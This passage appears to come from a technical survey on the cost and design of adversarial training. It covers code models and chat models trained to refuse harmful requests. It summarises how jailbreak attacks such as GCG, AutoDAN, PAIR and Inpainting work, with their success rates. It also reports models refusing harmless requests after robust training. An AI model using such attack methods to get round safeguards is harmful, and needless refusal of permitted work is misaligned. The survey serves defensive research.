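A pass is one forward and one backward run of the network over a batch. With $K$ rounds or search steps, the number of passes per weight update is:

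| Method | Passes | With $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| FreeLB and SPACE | $K$ | 3 |
| PGD, then a separate weight update | $K+1$ | 4 |

The single-step method of Miyato and colleagues is the last row with $K=1$, so it takes two passes. The seven-step search that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR10 takes eight passes, and their 40-step search on MNIST takes 41. Zhu and colleagues call a tenfold increase in running time "catastrophic" for large language models.

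FreeLB saves less computation than it appears to in the table. Its last perturbation step goes unused, so $K$ rounds of FreeLB end at the same perturbation as $K-1$ steps of PGD, and both take $K$ passes. FreeLB's advantage is that it also collects weight gradients from the earlier passes.

Perturbing only the names, as SPACE does, doesn't reduce the compute needed for a pass, because the gradient still has to go back through every layer to reach the embeddings.

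### Operations per pass

In a forward pass, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass does this twice, once to carry the gradient back to the previous layer and once to compute the gradient for the weights. A full pass therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations for one ascent step |
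|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 512 | $3.8\times10^{11}$ |
| A larger language model | 7 billion | 2,048 | $8.6\times10^{13}$ |

The larger model needs 224 times as many operations, because it has 56 times the parameters and processes four times the tokens. The rule is approximate. It includes the roughly 39 million CodeBERT parameters in the lookup table, which involves no multiplication, and omits the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add about a tenth to the rest. A closer estimate for CodeBERT is $2.9\times10^{11}$ operations.

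One can check the rule against a measured time. With the settings of Li and colleagues, SPACE makes three passes over 21,000 functions in each of five epochs, or 315,000 single-function passes. That comes to about $1.2\times10^{17}$ operations if every function fills 512 tokens. Han and colleagues measured 2,240 seconds for SPACE on defect detection, which would mean 54 trillion operations per second. A single data-centre GPU could plausibly reach that rate in reduced precision.

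At roughly 50 trillion operations per second, the 2,000-step search that Zhu's group used to measure robustness would take about 15 seconds per program on CodeBERT and 57 minutes on the 7-billion-parameter model.

Computing the weight gradients takes a third of the operations in the forward and backward passes combined, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as adding almost no computation once the backward pass is running. A PGD search step can leave these gradients out, so it takes four operations per parameter per token instead of FreeLB's six. Three such steps and a full weight update take $3\times4+6=18$, the same as three rounds of FreeLB. With ten steps, PGD needs 46 and FreeLB 60. Real running times may differ, since they also depend on moving data around the GPU.

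### Memory

The perturbation takes up very little memory. The table assumes 32-bit numbers, the Adam optimizer and, for the larger model, 4,096 numbers per token.

| Stored item | CodeBERT, 512 tokens | 7 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation for one input | 1.6 MB | 34 MB |
| Weights | 0.5 GB | 28 GB |
| Weight gradients | 0.5 GB | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 1.0 GB | 56 GB |

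Li and colleagues report that SPACE needed about 20 GB of memory on one GPU. They used an RTX 3090 with 24 GB for defect detection and question answering, and a Tesla V100 with 32 GB for code search. The weights, gradients and optimizer account for 2 GB of this. Most of the rest is probably activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. For a batch of 16 programs of 512 tokens, one copy of CodeBERT's attention scores across all 12 layers takes 2.4 GB, and training usually stores more than one copy.

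Extra search steps add time but almost no memory, because each backward pass releases its activations before the next forward pass begins. SPACE's 20 GB should therefore be close to what ordinary training needs with the same batch.

Attacking a model also takes much less memory than training it, because the weights stay fixed and the search needs no gradients or optimizer for them. Attacking a 7-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes 14 GB plus activations, while full training in 32-bit precision takes at least 112 GB.

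### Searching real programs

Trying every sequence of $k$ edits multiplies the work by the number of edit types raised to the power $k$. The next table shows the work for CodeBERT on Devign's 21,000 training functions, with the eight edit types used by Ramakrishnan's group. The figures are based on 50 trillion operations per second and one pass per program sketch.

| Edits in sequence | Sketches per function | Time for one epoch |
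|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 21 minutes |
| 2 | 64 | 2.9 hours |
| 3 | 512 | 23 hours |
| 4 | 4,096 | 7.7 days |
| 5 | 32,768 | 61 days |

Running the model once more on each finished program adds another third. The table also leaves out the time to make the edits. This explains why Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on one edit and sampled sequences of five only for testing.

The usual measure for black-box attacks is the number of queries, or forward runs of the model on a candidate program. Du and colleagues counted queries and measured running times for five attacks on three models and three tasks. Two of the attacks, WIR-Random and ACCENT, rename variables, either in order of their effect on the output or using replacements with similar embeddings. StyleTransfer makes random structural edits.

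| Attack | Average queries | Average minutes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 1,614 | 4.39 | 57.83 |
| ALERT | 1,946 | 4.31 | 20.32 |
| WIR-Random | 213 | 0.52 | 38.77 |
| ACCENT | 160 | 2.75 | 36.40 |
| StyleTransfer | 446 | 14.72 | 12.12 |

Du and colleagues conclude that more successful attacks generally need more queries. MHM fits this pattern, but WIR-Random succeeds nearly twice as often as ALERT with about a ninth of the queries. Its names are less natural, but that matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether a model fails. The number of queries doesn't determine running time, since StyleTransfer spends much of its time rewriting code.

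The average number of queries an attack makes also depends on how often it fails, because a failed attempt uses every query it is allowed, while a successful one can stop early. On code summarisation with CodeBERT, MHM succeeded 93.80% of the time and averaged 395 queries. On vulnerability detection with the same model, it succeeded 57.12% of the time and averaged 1,877. Adversarial training should therefore increase the number of queries needed to test a model. Programs with more identifiers also take more queries.

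ALERT averaged 2,719 queries and 2.02 minutes when attacking CodeBERT's vulnerability detector. If that time is per program, as the query rate suggests, testing 4,000 programs one after another would take 135 hours, and attacking all of Devign's training functions once would take about 29 days. A query is only a forward run, with two operations per parameter per token, but 2,719 queries still require about 300 times as many operations as SPACE's three passes.

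*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which introduced ALERT, reports that ALERT needed 49.62% fewer queries than MHM-NS, a version of MHM limited to natural-looking names. Du and colleagues instead compared ALERT with ordinary MHM and found that ALERT needed more queries in eight of nine comparisons. Ordinary MHM can use any name, so it succeeds more often and stops earlier, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

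ALERT's greedy search alone used 82.57% fewer queries than MHM-NS. Adding the genetic algorithm nearly triples the number of queries, but in experiments by Li's group it raised ALERT's success rate by only about five percentage points, so the greedy version is a reasonable first test.

### Measured times for three defences

Han and colleagues timed SPACE, RoPGen and their own defence, ENBECOME, on a test set of 1,000 programs. Preparation means training for SPACE and RoPGen, and making the edited copies of the test programs for ENBECOME.

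| Task | Defence | Preparation (s) | Each prediction (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | SPACE | 2,240 | 0.015 |
| Defect detection | RoPGen | 141,010 | 0.010 |
| Defect detection | ENBECOME | 1,328 | 0.724 |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 10,268 | 0.016 |
| Clone detection | RoPGen | 342,545 | 0.014 |
| Clone detection | ENBECOME | 1,365 | 1.535 |

SPACE took 37 minutes to train for defect detection, while RoPGen took 39 hours. RoPGen's extra time may come from rewriting programs in other styles. The small difference in their prediction times is probably a measurement effect, because both defences run the same network once per program.

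ENBECOME appears to have the cheapest preparation, but its 1,328 seconds cover only 1,000 programs. Every new program needs its own copies, so the preparation adds 1.328 seconds to each prediction. SPACE pays for its training once. It becomes cheaper after

$$n=\frac{2{,}240}{1.328+0.724-0.015}\approx1{,}100$$

predictions on defect detection, and after

$$n=\frac{10{,}268}{1.365+1.535-0.016}\approx3{,}560$$

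predictions on clone detection. RoPGen needs about 69,000 and 119,000 predictions to catch up with ENBECOME. For a scan of 100,000 functions for defects, the total would be about one hour with SPACE, 39 hours with RoPGen and 57 hours with ENBECOME.

These break-even points depend on several assumptions:

- Tuning: Li and colleagues chose SPACE's settings on validation data. Five full training runs to find good settings would raise the break-even point for defects from 1,100 to 5,500 predictions.
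- Existing training: a new model needs fine-tuning anyway. If SPACE replaces that run and ordinary training would take a third as long, SPACE's extra cost is about 1,490 seconds and the break-even point falls to about 730.
- Making copies: ENBECOME spends 13 milliseconds on each edited copy. If better code made this step almost free, SPACE would need about 3,160 predictions to become cheaper.

Han and colleagues argue that adversarial training takes too many resources to be practical for models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. The memory and access to weights that training requires support this argument. The number of operations supports it less, because ENBECOME's 100 forward runs also take more operations as the model grows. With Li's settings on Devign, SPACE takes about 1.9 million operations per parameter per token of program length, while ENBECOME takes 200 for each prediction. By this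 count, the two methods take the same number of operations at about 9,500 predictions for a model of any size, if program length stays the same.

### A team that dropped FreeLB

*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for a logical reasoning competition, that was affected by the computation extra passes require. The competition used natural language, not code. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of how plausible it sounded. In one subtask, it also had to ignore irrelevant sentences.

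On that subtask, the team's base model scored 57.53 with FreeLB and 45.03 without it. It also scored 57.53 when the team replaced FreeLB and its companion loss with a method that penalizes the model for giving different outputs on a simple argument and a reworded version of it. The team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model, to avoid multiplying the training time. The larger model scored a perfect 100 with the replacement method, but the team reports no result for that model with FreeLB.

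The tie is weak evidence that the two methods work equally well. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 190 arguments, on which each version would have made one mistake. The competition score also penalizes bias heavily, so changing a few answers can change it a lot.

The alternative sometimes needed a lot of computation too. For a subtask in 12 languages, it took 24 forward passes per example, and Shaikh and colleagues cut the training data to about 4% because they lacked the computing power for more. For code, a similar method could compare a program with one renamed copy. This would need fewer passes than a long search, but a random renaming is unlikely to be the worst one.

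### Ways to economize

The simplest way to reduce computation is to take fewer search steps. Reducing SPACE from three rounds to two saves a third of the operations and leaves one useful step. This may lose little at SPACE's printed step size, but with a larger perturbation budget, a short search is more likely to miss the worst perturbation.

Random noise needs no search, so a developer could add it to the single pass of ordinary training. However, Li and colleagues used three passes per update when they got much of SPACE's accuracy gain by adding noise to names, so this took about as much compute as SPACE. Nobody has shown that one noisy pass gives the same benefit.

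Another method, YOPO, makes extra updates to the perturbation using only the first part of the network. It saves computation by holding the gradient from the later layers fixed, but that gradient becomes less accurate as the perturbation moves. Zhu and colleagues compared YOPO with FreeLB on three English tasks, using three full passes for both. YOPO's median scores were 0.7 to 1.2 points lower. The comparison didn't cover YOPO with fewer full passes, where it could save time.

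Developers who train on real programs can save time by attacking only part of the data. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) attacks a random 10% of the training set for CodeGPTSensor+, a detector of machine-written code. At ALERT's speed, attacking 10% of Devign would take three days instead of 29. The paper then fine-tunes the detector on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial programs. One adversarial version of each sampled program would make up only 9% of the data if every original were kept, so reaching 30% requires repeating some adversarial examples or leaving out some originals. With this method, the model trains on fewer kinds of attack, and the attacks don't adapt as its weights change during fine-tuning.

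Searching over vectors usually takes less compute than searching over tokens, but it may protect less well against real text. *SecPO* (2026) tests this saving in compute with five or ten embedding steps in language-model safety training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that the protection transfers poorly to added text about as long as the prompt.

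Halving the number of input tokens halves the operations in most of the network and cuts the memory for attention scores by three quarters. Li and colleagues limited code to 320 tokens for search and 256 for question answering with CodeBERT, so the model couldn't learn from anything past those limits, including names that first appear there.

A developer can save memory without shortening the program by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. This technique, called gradient checkpointing, adds at most one forward run per pass, or about a third more operations. It leaves the search unchanged apart from small rounding differences. Storing numbers in 16 bits also saves memory, but rounding can erase perturbations as small as SPACE's.

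ENBECOME's cost falls in proportion to the number of copies. Han and colleagues didn't test the vote with fewer than 100 copies, though a smaller number might be enough. A certificate does need many copies. For a program with seven identifiers, a unanimous vote and the corrected certificate from the previous section, the trade-off is:

| Copies | Estimated time per prediction (s) | Certified renamings |
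|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.05 | 3 |

Testing can also take less compute. Using a random sample of 400 programs instead of 4,000 cuts ALERT's running time from 135 hours to 13.5, but raises the standard error of a success rate near 50% from 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. A developer can also run a faster attack such as WIR-Random first, then use ALERT only on the programs it fails to break. This gives the same robust accuracy as running both attacks on every program, but it doesn't measure ALERT's success rate on the full test set.

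## Applying the method to large language models

A large language model writes its answer token by token instead of returning one label like a defect detector. To train it against the worst case, a developer has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, what the adversary should aim for and which weights to update. The methods below come from work on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests.

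### The loss for a generated answer

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is a sum over the answer:

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log f_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. One backward pass computes the gradient of the whole sum with respect to the prompt's embeddings, so gradient ascent works as before.

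In code, however, a few tokens can decide whether a program is secure. Suppose a 200-token program is safe only because of one token, and an attack lowers that token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1. The average loss per token rises by just 0.01. An adversary who maximizes the average loss could raise it more by making the model less sure of its comments and spacing.

For chat models, researchers therefore usually give the attack a target. Let $y$ be a safe answer and $\hat y$ a harmful one. The attack looks for the permitted perturbation that makes $\hat y$ most likely:

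$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in S(x)}\ \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

The developer then trains the model to prefer $y$ at that point. For a chat model, $y$ is a refusal. For secure code, $y$ could be a secure program and $\hat y$ the same program with a vulnerability.

Danskin's theorem only partly covers training with a targeted search, because it requires the search and the training to use the same loss. A targeted search can miss a perturbation that makes the safe answer unlikely without making the harmful one more likely, such as one that leads the model to write code that doesn't compile.

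Developers also rarely update all the weights of a large model. A common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W=W_0+AB$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Only these need weight gradients and optimizer averages. The search for a perturbation stays the same.

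### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced two ways to train on such perturbations. Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, adds up two losses. The adversarial loss applies to harmful requests:

$$J_{\text{adv}}=-\log f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)$$

The loss on harmful examples has two terms. The first trains the model toward the refusal, and the second trains it away from the harmful answer. The utility loss is the ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which stops the model from learning to refuse everything. Each batch has seven harmless examples for every harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues also put cut-offs on both terms of the harmful-example loss, because models with a very strong second term stopped answering harmless requests.

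The search takes ten steps and perturbs every prompt token separately. The budget for each token is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. This fraction is 0.05 to 0.1 in the main text, but the table of settings lists 0.3 for CAT on the two smallest models. A relative budget is easier to interpret than SPACE's absolute step sizes.

The other method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model $\theta_0$ on the unperturbed prompt:

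$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad J=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.1, and the attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.4. Then $h=-2.08$ and the loss is 16.6. To reach the target, the model must make the refusal about 44 times as likely as the harmful answer under attack, compared with 6 times in the original model without one. Going further raises the loss again, which limits how far the model drifts. (The printed objective has an extra minus sign that would push $h$ away from its target, so an implementation should minimize the square.)

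Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 harmful requests, using attacks made of real tokens. GCG uses gradients to choose a suffix for the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly. R2D2 is an earlier training method that uses GCG suffixes instead of vectors. The numbers are success rates in percent.

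| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | none | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | none | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | none | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | none | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
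| Zephyr | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Zephyr | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | none | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's table labels the trained Zephyr model "CAPO", but its text and settings describe CAT. The text also gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40%, not 60%.

Training on vectors clearly helped against real tokens, which gives some hope that it will also help against renaming. But PAIR still succeeded 77.5% of the time on Mistral. PAIR can change the wording and length of a whole request, and a ball around the original embeddings doesn't contain such changes. The sample is also small, and even zero successes in 40 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

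Two ablations are relevant to designing a method for code that needs less compute. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points, so the gain came from the perturbations. SPACE's experiments lack this control. On Gemma, one search step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, though with slightly lower scores on general knowledge tests. This was only one comparison with one attack, but it suggests trying one step first.

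They also suggest using the loss under a continuous attack as a quick proxy for the loss under GCG, because the two had a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma. That is too little evidence to justify replacing tests on real tokens with this proxy.

Some of the robust models also refused harmless requests. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of 40 harmless questions, down from 97.5%. The R2D2 model answered 42.5%.

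### Perturbing rewritten prompts

PAIR's success suggests that the training examples should include rewritten prompts. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, do this by placing the ball around a paraphrase instead of the original request. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$, their perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\{E(x')+\delta \,:\, x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

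Half of the batches use the original requests and half use paraphrases of them, and the CAT search then perturbs both. A language model writes the paraphrases using 40 persuasion strategies, and this costs less than a dollar per training run.

The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack method succeeded. The methods include plain requests, human-written prompts and five automated attacks.

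| Model | No defence | CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 90 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 100 | 7.5 | not tested |

Neither vectors nor paraphrases alone protect these models well. Alternating between them, without perturbing the paraphrases, gave 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama3, so combining the two in the same example seems to help. The paper's text gives MixAT's result on Zephyr as 12.5%, one request fewer than in the table. The abstract's claim of less than 20% doesn't hold for Llama3-8B without GCG examples.

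Dékány and colleagues also computed all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model. The share of requests with a successful attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3. This is direct evidence that adversarial examples should be computed against the current weights, as the min-max objective requires.

MixAT made the models much less helpful. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama3-8B answered 98% before MixAT and 40% afterwards. Qwen2.5-32B went from 98.8% to 47.2%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the problem. Developers can partly remedy it by multiplying the LoRA matrix $A$ by a number between 0.5 and 1 after training. This weakens the added weights and gives a range of compromises between robustness and helpfulness without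 retraining.

### The distribution gap

Even when worst-case training finds the most harmful point around every training prompt, the model can still fail on prompts outside those regions. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that simple changes, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it, can cause this failure.

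Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any order. They fix the start of a harmful answer and have the model write prompts that could lead to it. For each kind of harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that work best. CAT then perturbs the embeddings of the resulting 1,600 prompts. They set no effective limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number and length of the steps restrict it.

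The paper supports the method with a bound. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the generated prompts differ from the true distribution by an average total variation distance of $\tau$ (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap). Then the average worst-case losses under the two distributions differ by at most $2M\tau$. This is a reason to use realistic prompts, but the paper doesn't measure $\tau$, so the bound doesn't guarantee any particular level of robustness.

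The next table compares the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded in the two groups' tests. The groups used different requests, attacks and judges of harm.

| Model | Training | Tests by Dékány and colleagues (%) | Tests by Hu and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 82.5 | 88 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT with GCG examples | 15.0 | 77 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | not tested | 36 |
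| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 92.5 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT with GCG examples | 5.0 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | not tested | 18 |

MixAT's failure rate rose from 15% to 77% on Llama3 and from 5% to 75% on Qwen, almost entirely because of one new attack, Inpainting. None of the other four attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time against either model. A robustness figure from a fixed set of attacks can therefore go out of date quickly.

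DAT's advantage over CAT also needs careful interpretation, because Inpainting generates its prompts with the same diffusion method that DAT uses in training. On Llama3, Inpainting succeeded 32% of the time against DAT, compared with 88% against CAT. DAT did no better overall than CAT against the other four attacks. For example, GCG's success rate was higher against DAT (8%, compared with 4% against CAT), while PAIR's was lower (8%, compared with 13%). On Qwen, DAT also did better than CAT against GCG, PAIR and an attack that makes random changes to the text, which is better evidence of a general gain.

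The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. At equal helpfulness, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of Inpainting attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%. For code, this suggests choosing renamed programs that fool the model rather than adding many random ones. After training on the diffusion prompts without embedding perturbations, the random-change attack still succeeded 88% of the time, so the inner search was still necessary.

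### Giving difficult examples more weight

CAT averages the loss over all harmful examples, so a few very bad failures can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the same perturbations but give more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Their method, WARDEN, chooses the worst set of weights within a limited distance of equal weighting. For $B$ examples with losses $J_1,\dots,J_B$, this amounts to minimizing

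$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\frac{J_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $r$ is its limit, and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. A lower $\lambda$ puts more weight on difficult examples. The version that usually worked best solves for $\lambda$ in every batch.

For instance, if four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, ordinary averaging gives each 25% of the weight. With $r=0.1$, a common setting in the experiments, the difficult example gets 46% and the others get 18% each.

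The table shows the average success rate over four attacks and the share of 40 harmless questions that the model answered.

| Model and base method | Attack success, before → with WARDEN (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

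The gain is largest where the base method was weakest. However, Zephyr with CAPO stopped answering half of the harmless questions, which could account for much of its robustness. Another version of WARDEN, which learns $\lambda$ gradually, reduced the attack success rate on Llama3 with CAT to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless questions.

The four attacks were plain harmful requests, human-written prompts, AutoDAN and GCG. Zhang and colleagues left out PAIR and Inpainting, the attacks that most exposed CAT's weaknesses in the other papers. They acknowledge that reweighting known examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

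### Running times, and whether code models are too large

Han and colleagues called adversarial training impractical for code models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. The original StarCoder has about 15 billion parameters and the smallest CodeLlama has 7 billion, so the chat models above are about as large. The table lists the training times from Dékány and colleagues, converted to GPU-hours.

| Model | GPU | CAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG examples |
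|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | A100 | 13.3 | 8.0 | not given |
| Zephyr-7B | H200 | not given | 2.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | H200 | 11.3 | 6.0 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | H200 | 22.7 | 10.5 | not given |

The largest MixAT run cost about $53. MixAT is cheaper than CAT here because it makes 300 weight updates instead of 760, although each MixAT update on Zephyr took about 50% longer.

How much computation is saved by using vectors instead of tokens depends on how one counts. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to attack one example, while CAT needs 20. Their headline figure, 299 times less computation over all of training, is for CAPO. Their counts for CAT give a factor of 708, but CAT also attacks only about a tenth as many examples as R2D2. In measured time, Dékány and colleagues list 128 A100-hours for R2D2, about ten times as many as for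 CAT. Adding a small share of examples from GCG, which searches over real tokens, made MixAT take roughly eight times as much compute.

There are no comparable timings for the two methods from 2026, WARDEN and DAT. WARDEN should add almost no time, because it only reweights losses that the base method has already computed. DAT has to generate and test 100,000 prompts before training starts, and it takes 20 or 40 search steps instead of ten.

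Han and colleagues' claim is too strong if it refers to model size alone. LoRA removes most of the memory problem. With it, MixAT used 52 GB for Zephyr on one H200 and 198 GB for Qwen2.5-32B on two. A rough scaling from MixAT's speed suggests that running SPACE on Devign, with its three passes and five epochs, would take about 29 H200-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Many research groups could afford this, though tuning would multiply the total.

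The claim still holds for developers who can't access the weights, and it may hold for much larger models. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test a model with 70 billion parameters, and none of these papers tests one with more than 32 billion.

### What does not carry over to code

These results show that the training is feasible at this size, but not that it would make a code model robust to renaming, because the chat experiments don't include the constraint that a program must keep its behaviour. Hu and colleagues explicitly treat prompts as triggers for harmful answers, not as inputs whose meaning the adversary must preserve. CAT also lacks both of SPACE's restrictions, since it perturbs every token and perturbs each one separately.

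The right answer is also simpler for a chat model, because CAT trains the model to respond to every harmful request with the same short apology. A coding model can't use one safe answer for every task, and each task usually has many correct programs. Renaming a variable in the prompt can also change the correct answer. If `width` becomes `w`, the completion must use `w`, whereas a defect label would stay the same.

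Pushing the model away from an insecure program can also push it away from ordinary code, which makes up most of that program. For example, if the secure and insecure versions differ only in one function call, lowering the probability of the whole insecure version also makes the harmless lines after the call less likely. It would be safer to apply the "away" loss only to the tokens that differ.

### Secure code generation under changed prompts

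Existing defences for code generation already struggle with much simpler changes. In January 2026, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues) tested three of them. SVEN is the closest to the methods in this section because it prepends a learned sequence of continuous vectors to the prompt to steer the model toward secure code. SafeCoder fine-tunes CodeLlama-7B with LoRA on secure and insecure programs. PromSec repeatedly repairs code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner reports no vulnerabilities.

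The attacks on SVEN and SafeCoder change only comments and other descriptions in the prompt. On the defences' original tests, reversing the security advice in the comments lowered the share of programs that the scanner CodeQL classified as secure from 93.7% to about 81% for SVEN and from 89.0% to 80.6% for SafeCoder. Rewriting comments as informal questions from a student lowered that share by about 9 percentage points for SVEN and 3 for SafeCoder.

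Reversing the advice changes the prompt's meaning, since the model is then asked for something insecure. The informal questions are a fairer test of robustness because they keep the task the same.

A scanner can also rate a program as secure when the program doesn't work. Tessa and colleagues therefore used a second benchmark, whose tests check whether programs both work and are secure. The numbers are percentages of all expected programs.

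| Defence | Secure according to CodeQL | Passes the tests | Passes with reversed advice | Passes with informal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The main result, in the second column of numbers, is that very few programs were both secure and functional even before an attack. The changed prompts made this worse, partly because the models often wrote nothing. SafeCoder produced 73.4% of the expected programs with normal prompts and 45.7% with informal questions. Among the programs it produced, the share that passed fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

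Tessa and colleagues emphasize different figures, a "consensus" of 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5% before the attack. They describe the consensus as the share of programs that pass every scanner and every test. That share can't be higher than the share that passes the tests alone, but the reported figures are higher for all three defences. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they nearly match the share that GPT-4o judged secure, so the consensus probably doesn't include the tests.

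The audit doesn't report how the same models score on this benchmark without a defence. The base models are small and fairly old, and SafeCoder's model solves only 35.9% of the problems in the general benchmark HumanEval on its first attempt. The low scores may therefore be due more to the models' weak programming ability than to damage from the defences. The audit also didn't rename variables when testing SVEN and SafeCoder, so its results don't show how well their learned vectors and added weights would resist that attack.

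Still, writing the broken programs is the coding equivalent of a chat model refusing every request. A worst-case method for code generation has to measure whether the programs work, or training may reward the model for writing programs that do nothing.

### A proposal for sharing perturbations in a decoder

SPACE's shared perturbations could be combined with CAT's losses and MixAT's real examples. The following procedure is an untested proposal. It assumes one secure completion, one insecure completion and a prompt containing code.

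```
1   parse the prompt with each completion; list the local names
2   in half the batches: give some names real replacements in all three texts
3   for each name i:  delta[i] = 0             # one vector per name
4   repeat K times:
5       add delta[i] to every row of name i, in the prompt and completions
6       A = log-probability(insecure) - log-probability(secure)
7       for each name i:
8           g = gradient of A for delta[i]
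9           if norm(g) > 0:
10              delta[i] = project(delta[i] + eta * g / norm(g))
11  loss = adversarial loss at delta + ordinary loss on unchanged programs
12  update the LoRA weights to lower the loss
```

Line 1 should locate names by their position in the text, because the tokenizer may split two occurrences of a name differently. SPACE uses a separate row for each sub-word, which would make such occurrences hard to match. Using one vector for all of a name's sub-words avoids this problem but makes the perturbation set smaller.

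Line 2 uses MixAT's main idea. Real renaming covers names with more or fewer tokens, and it also changes the names in the correct completion. The search over vectors then covers the area around each renamed program.

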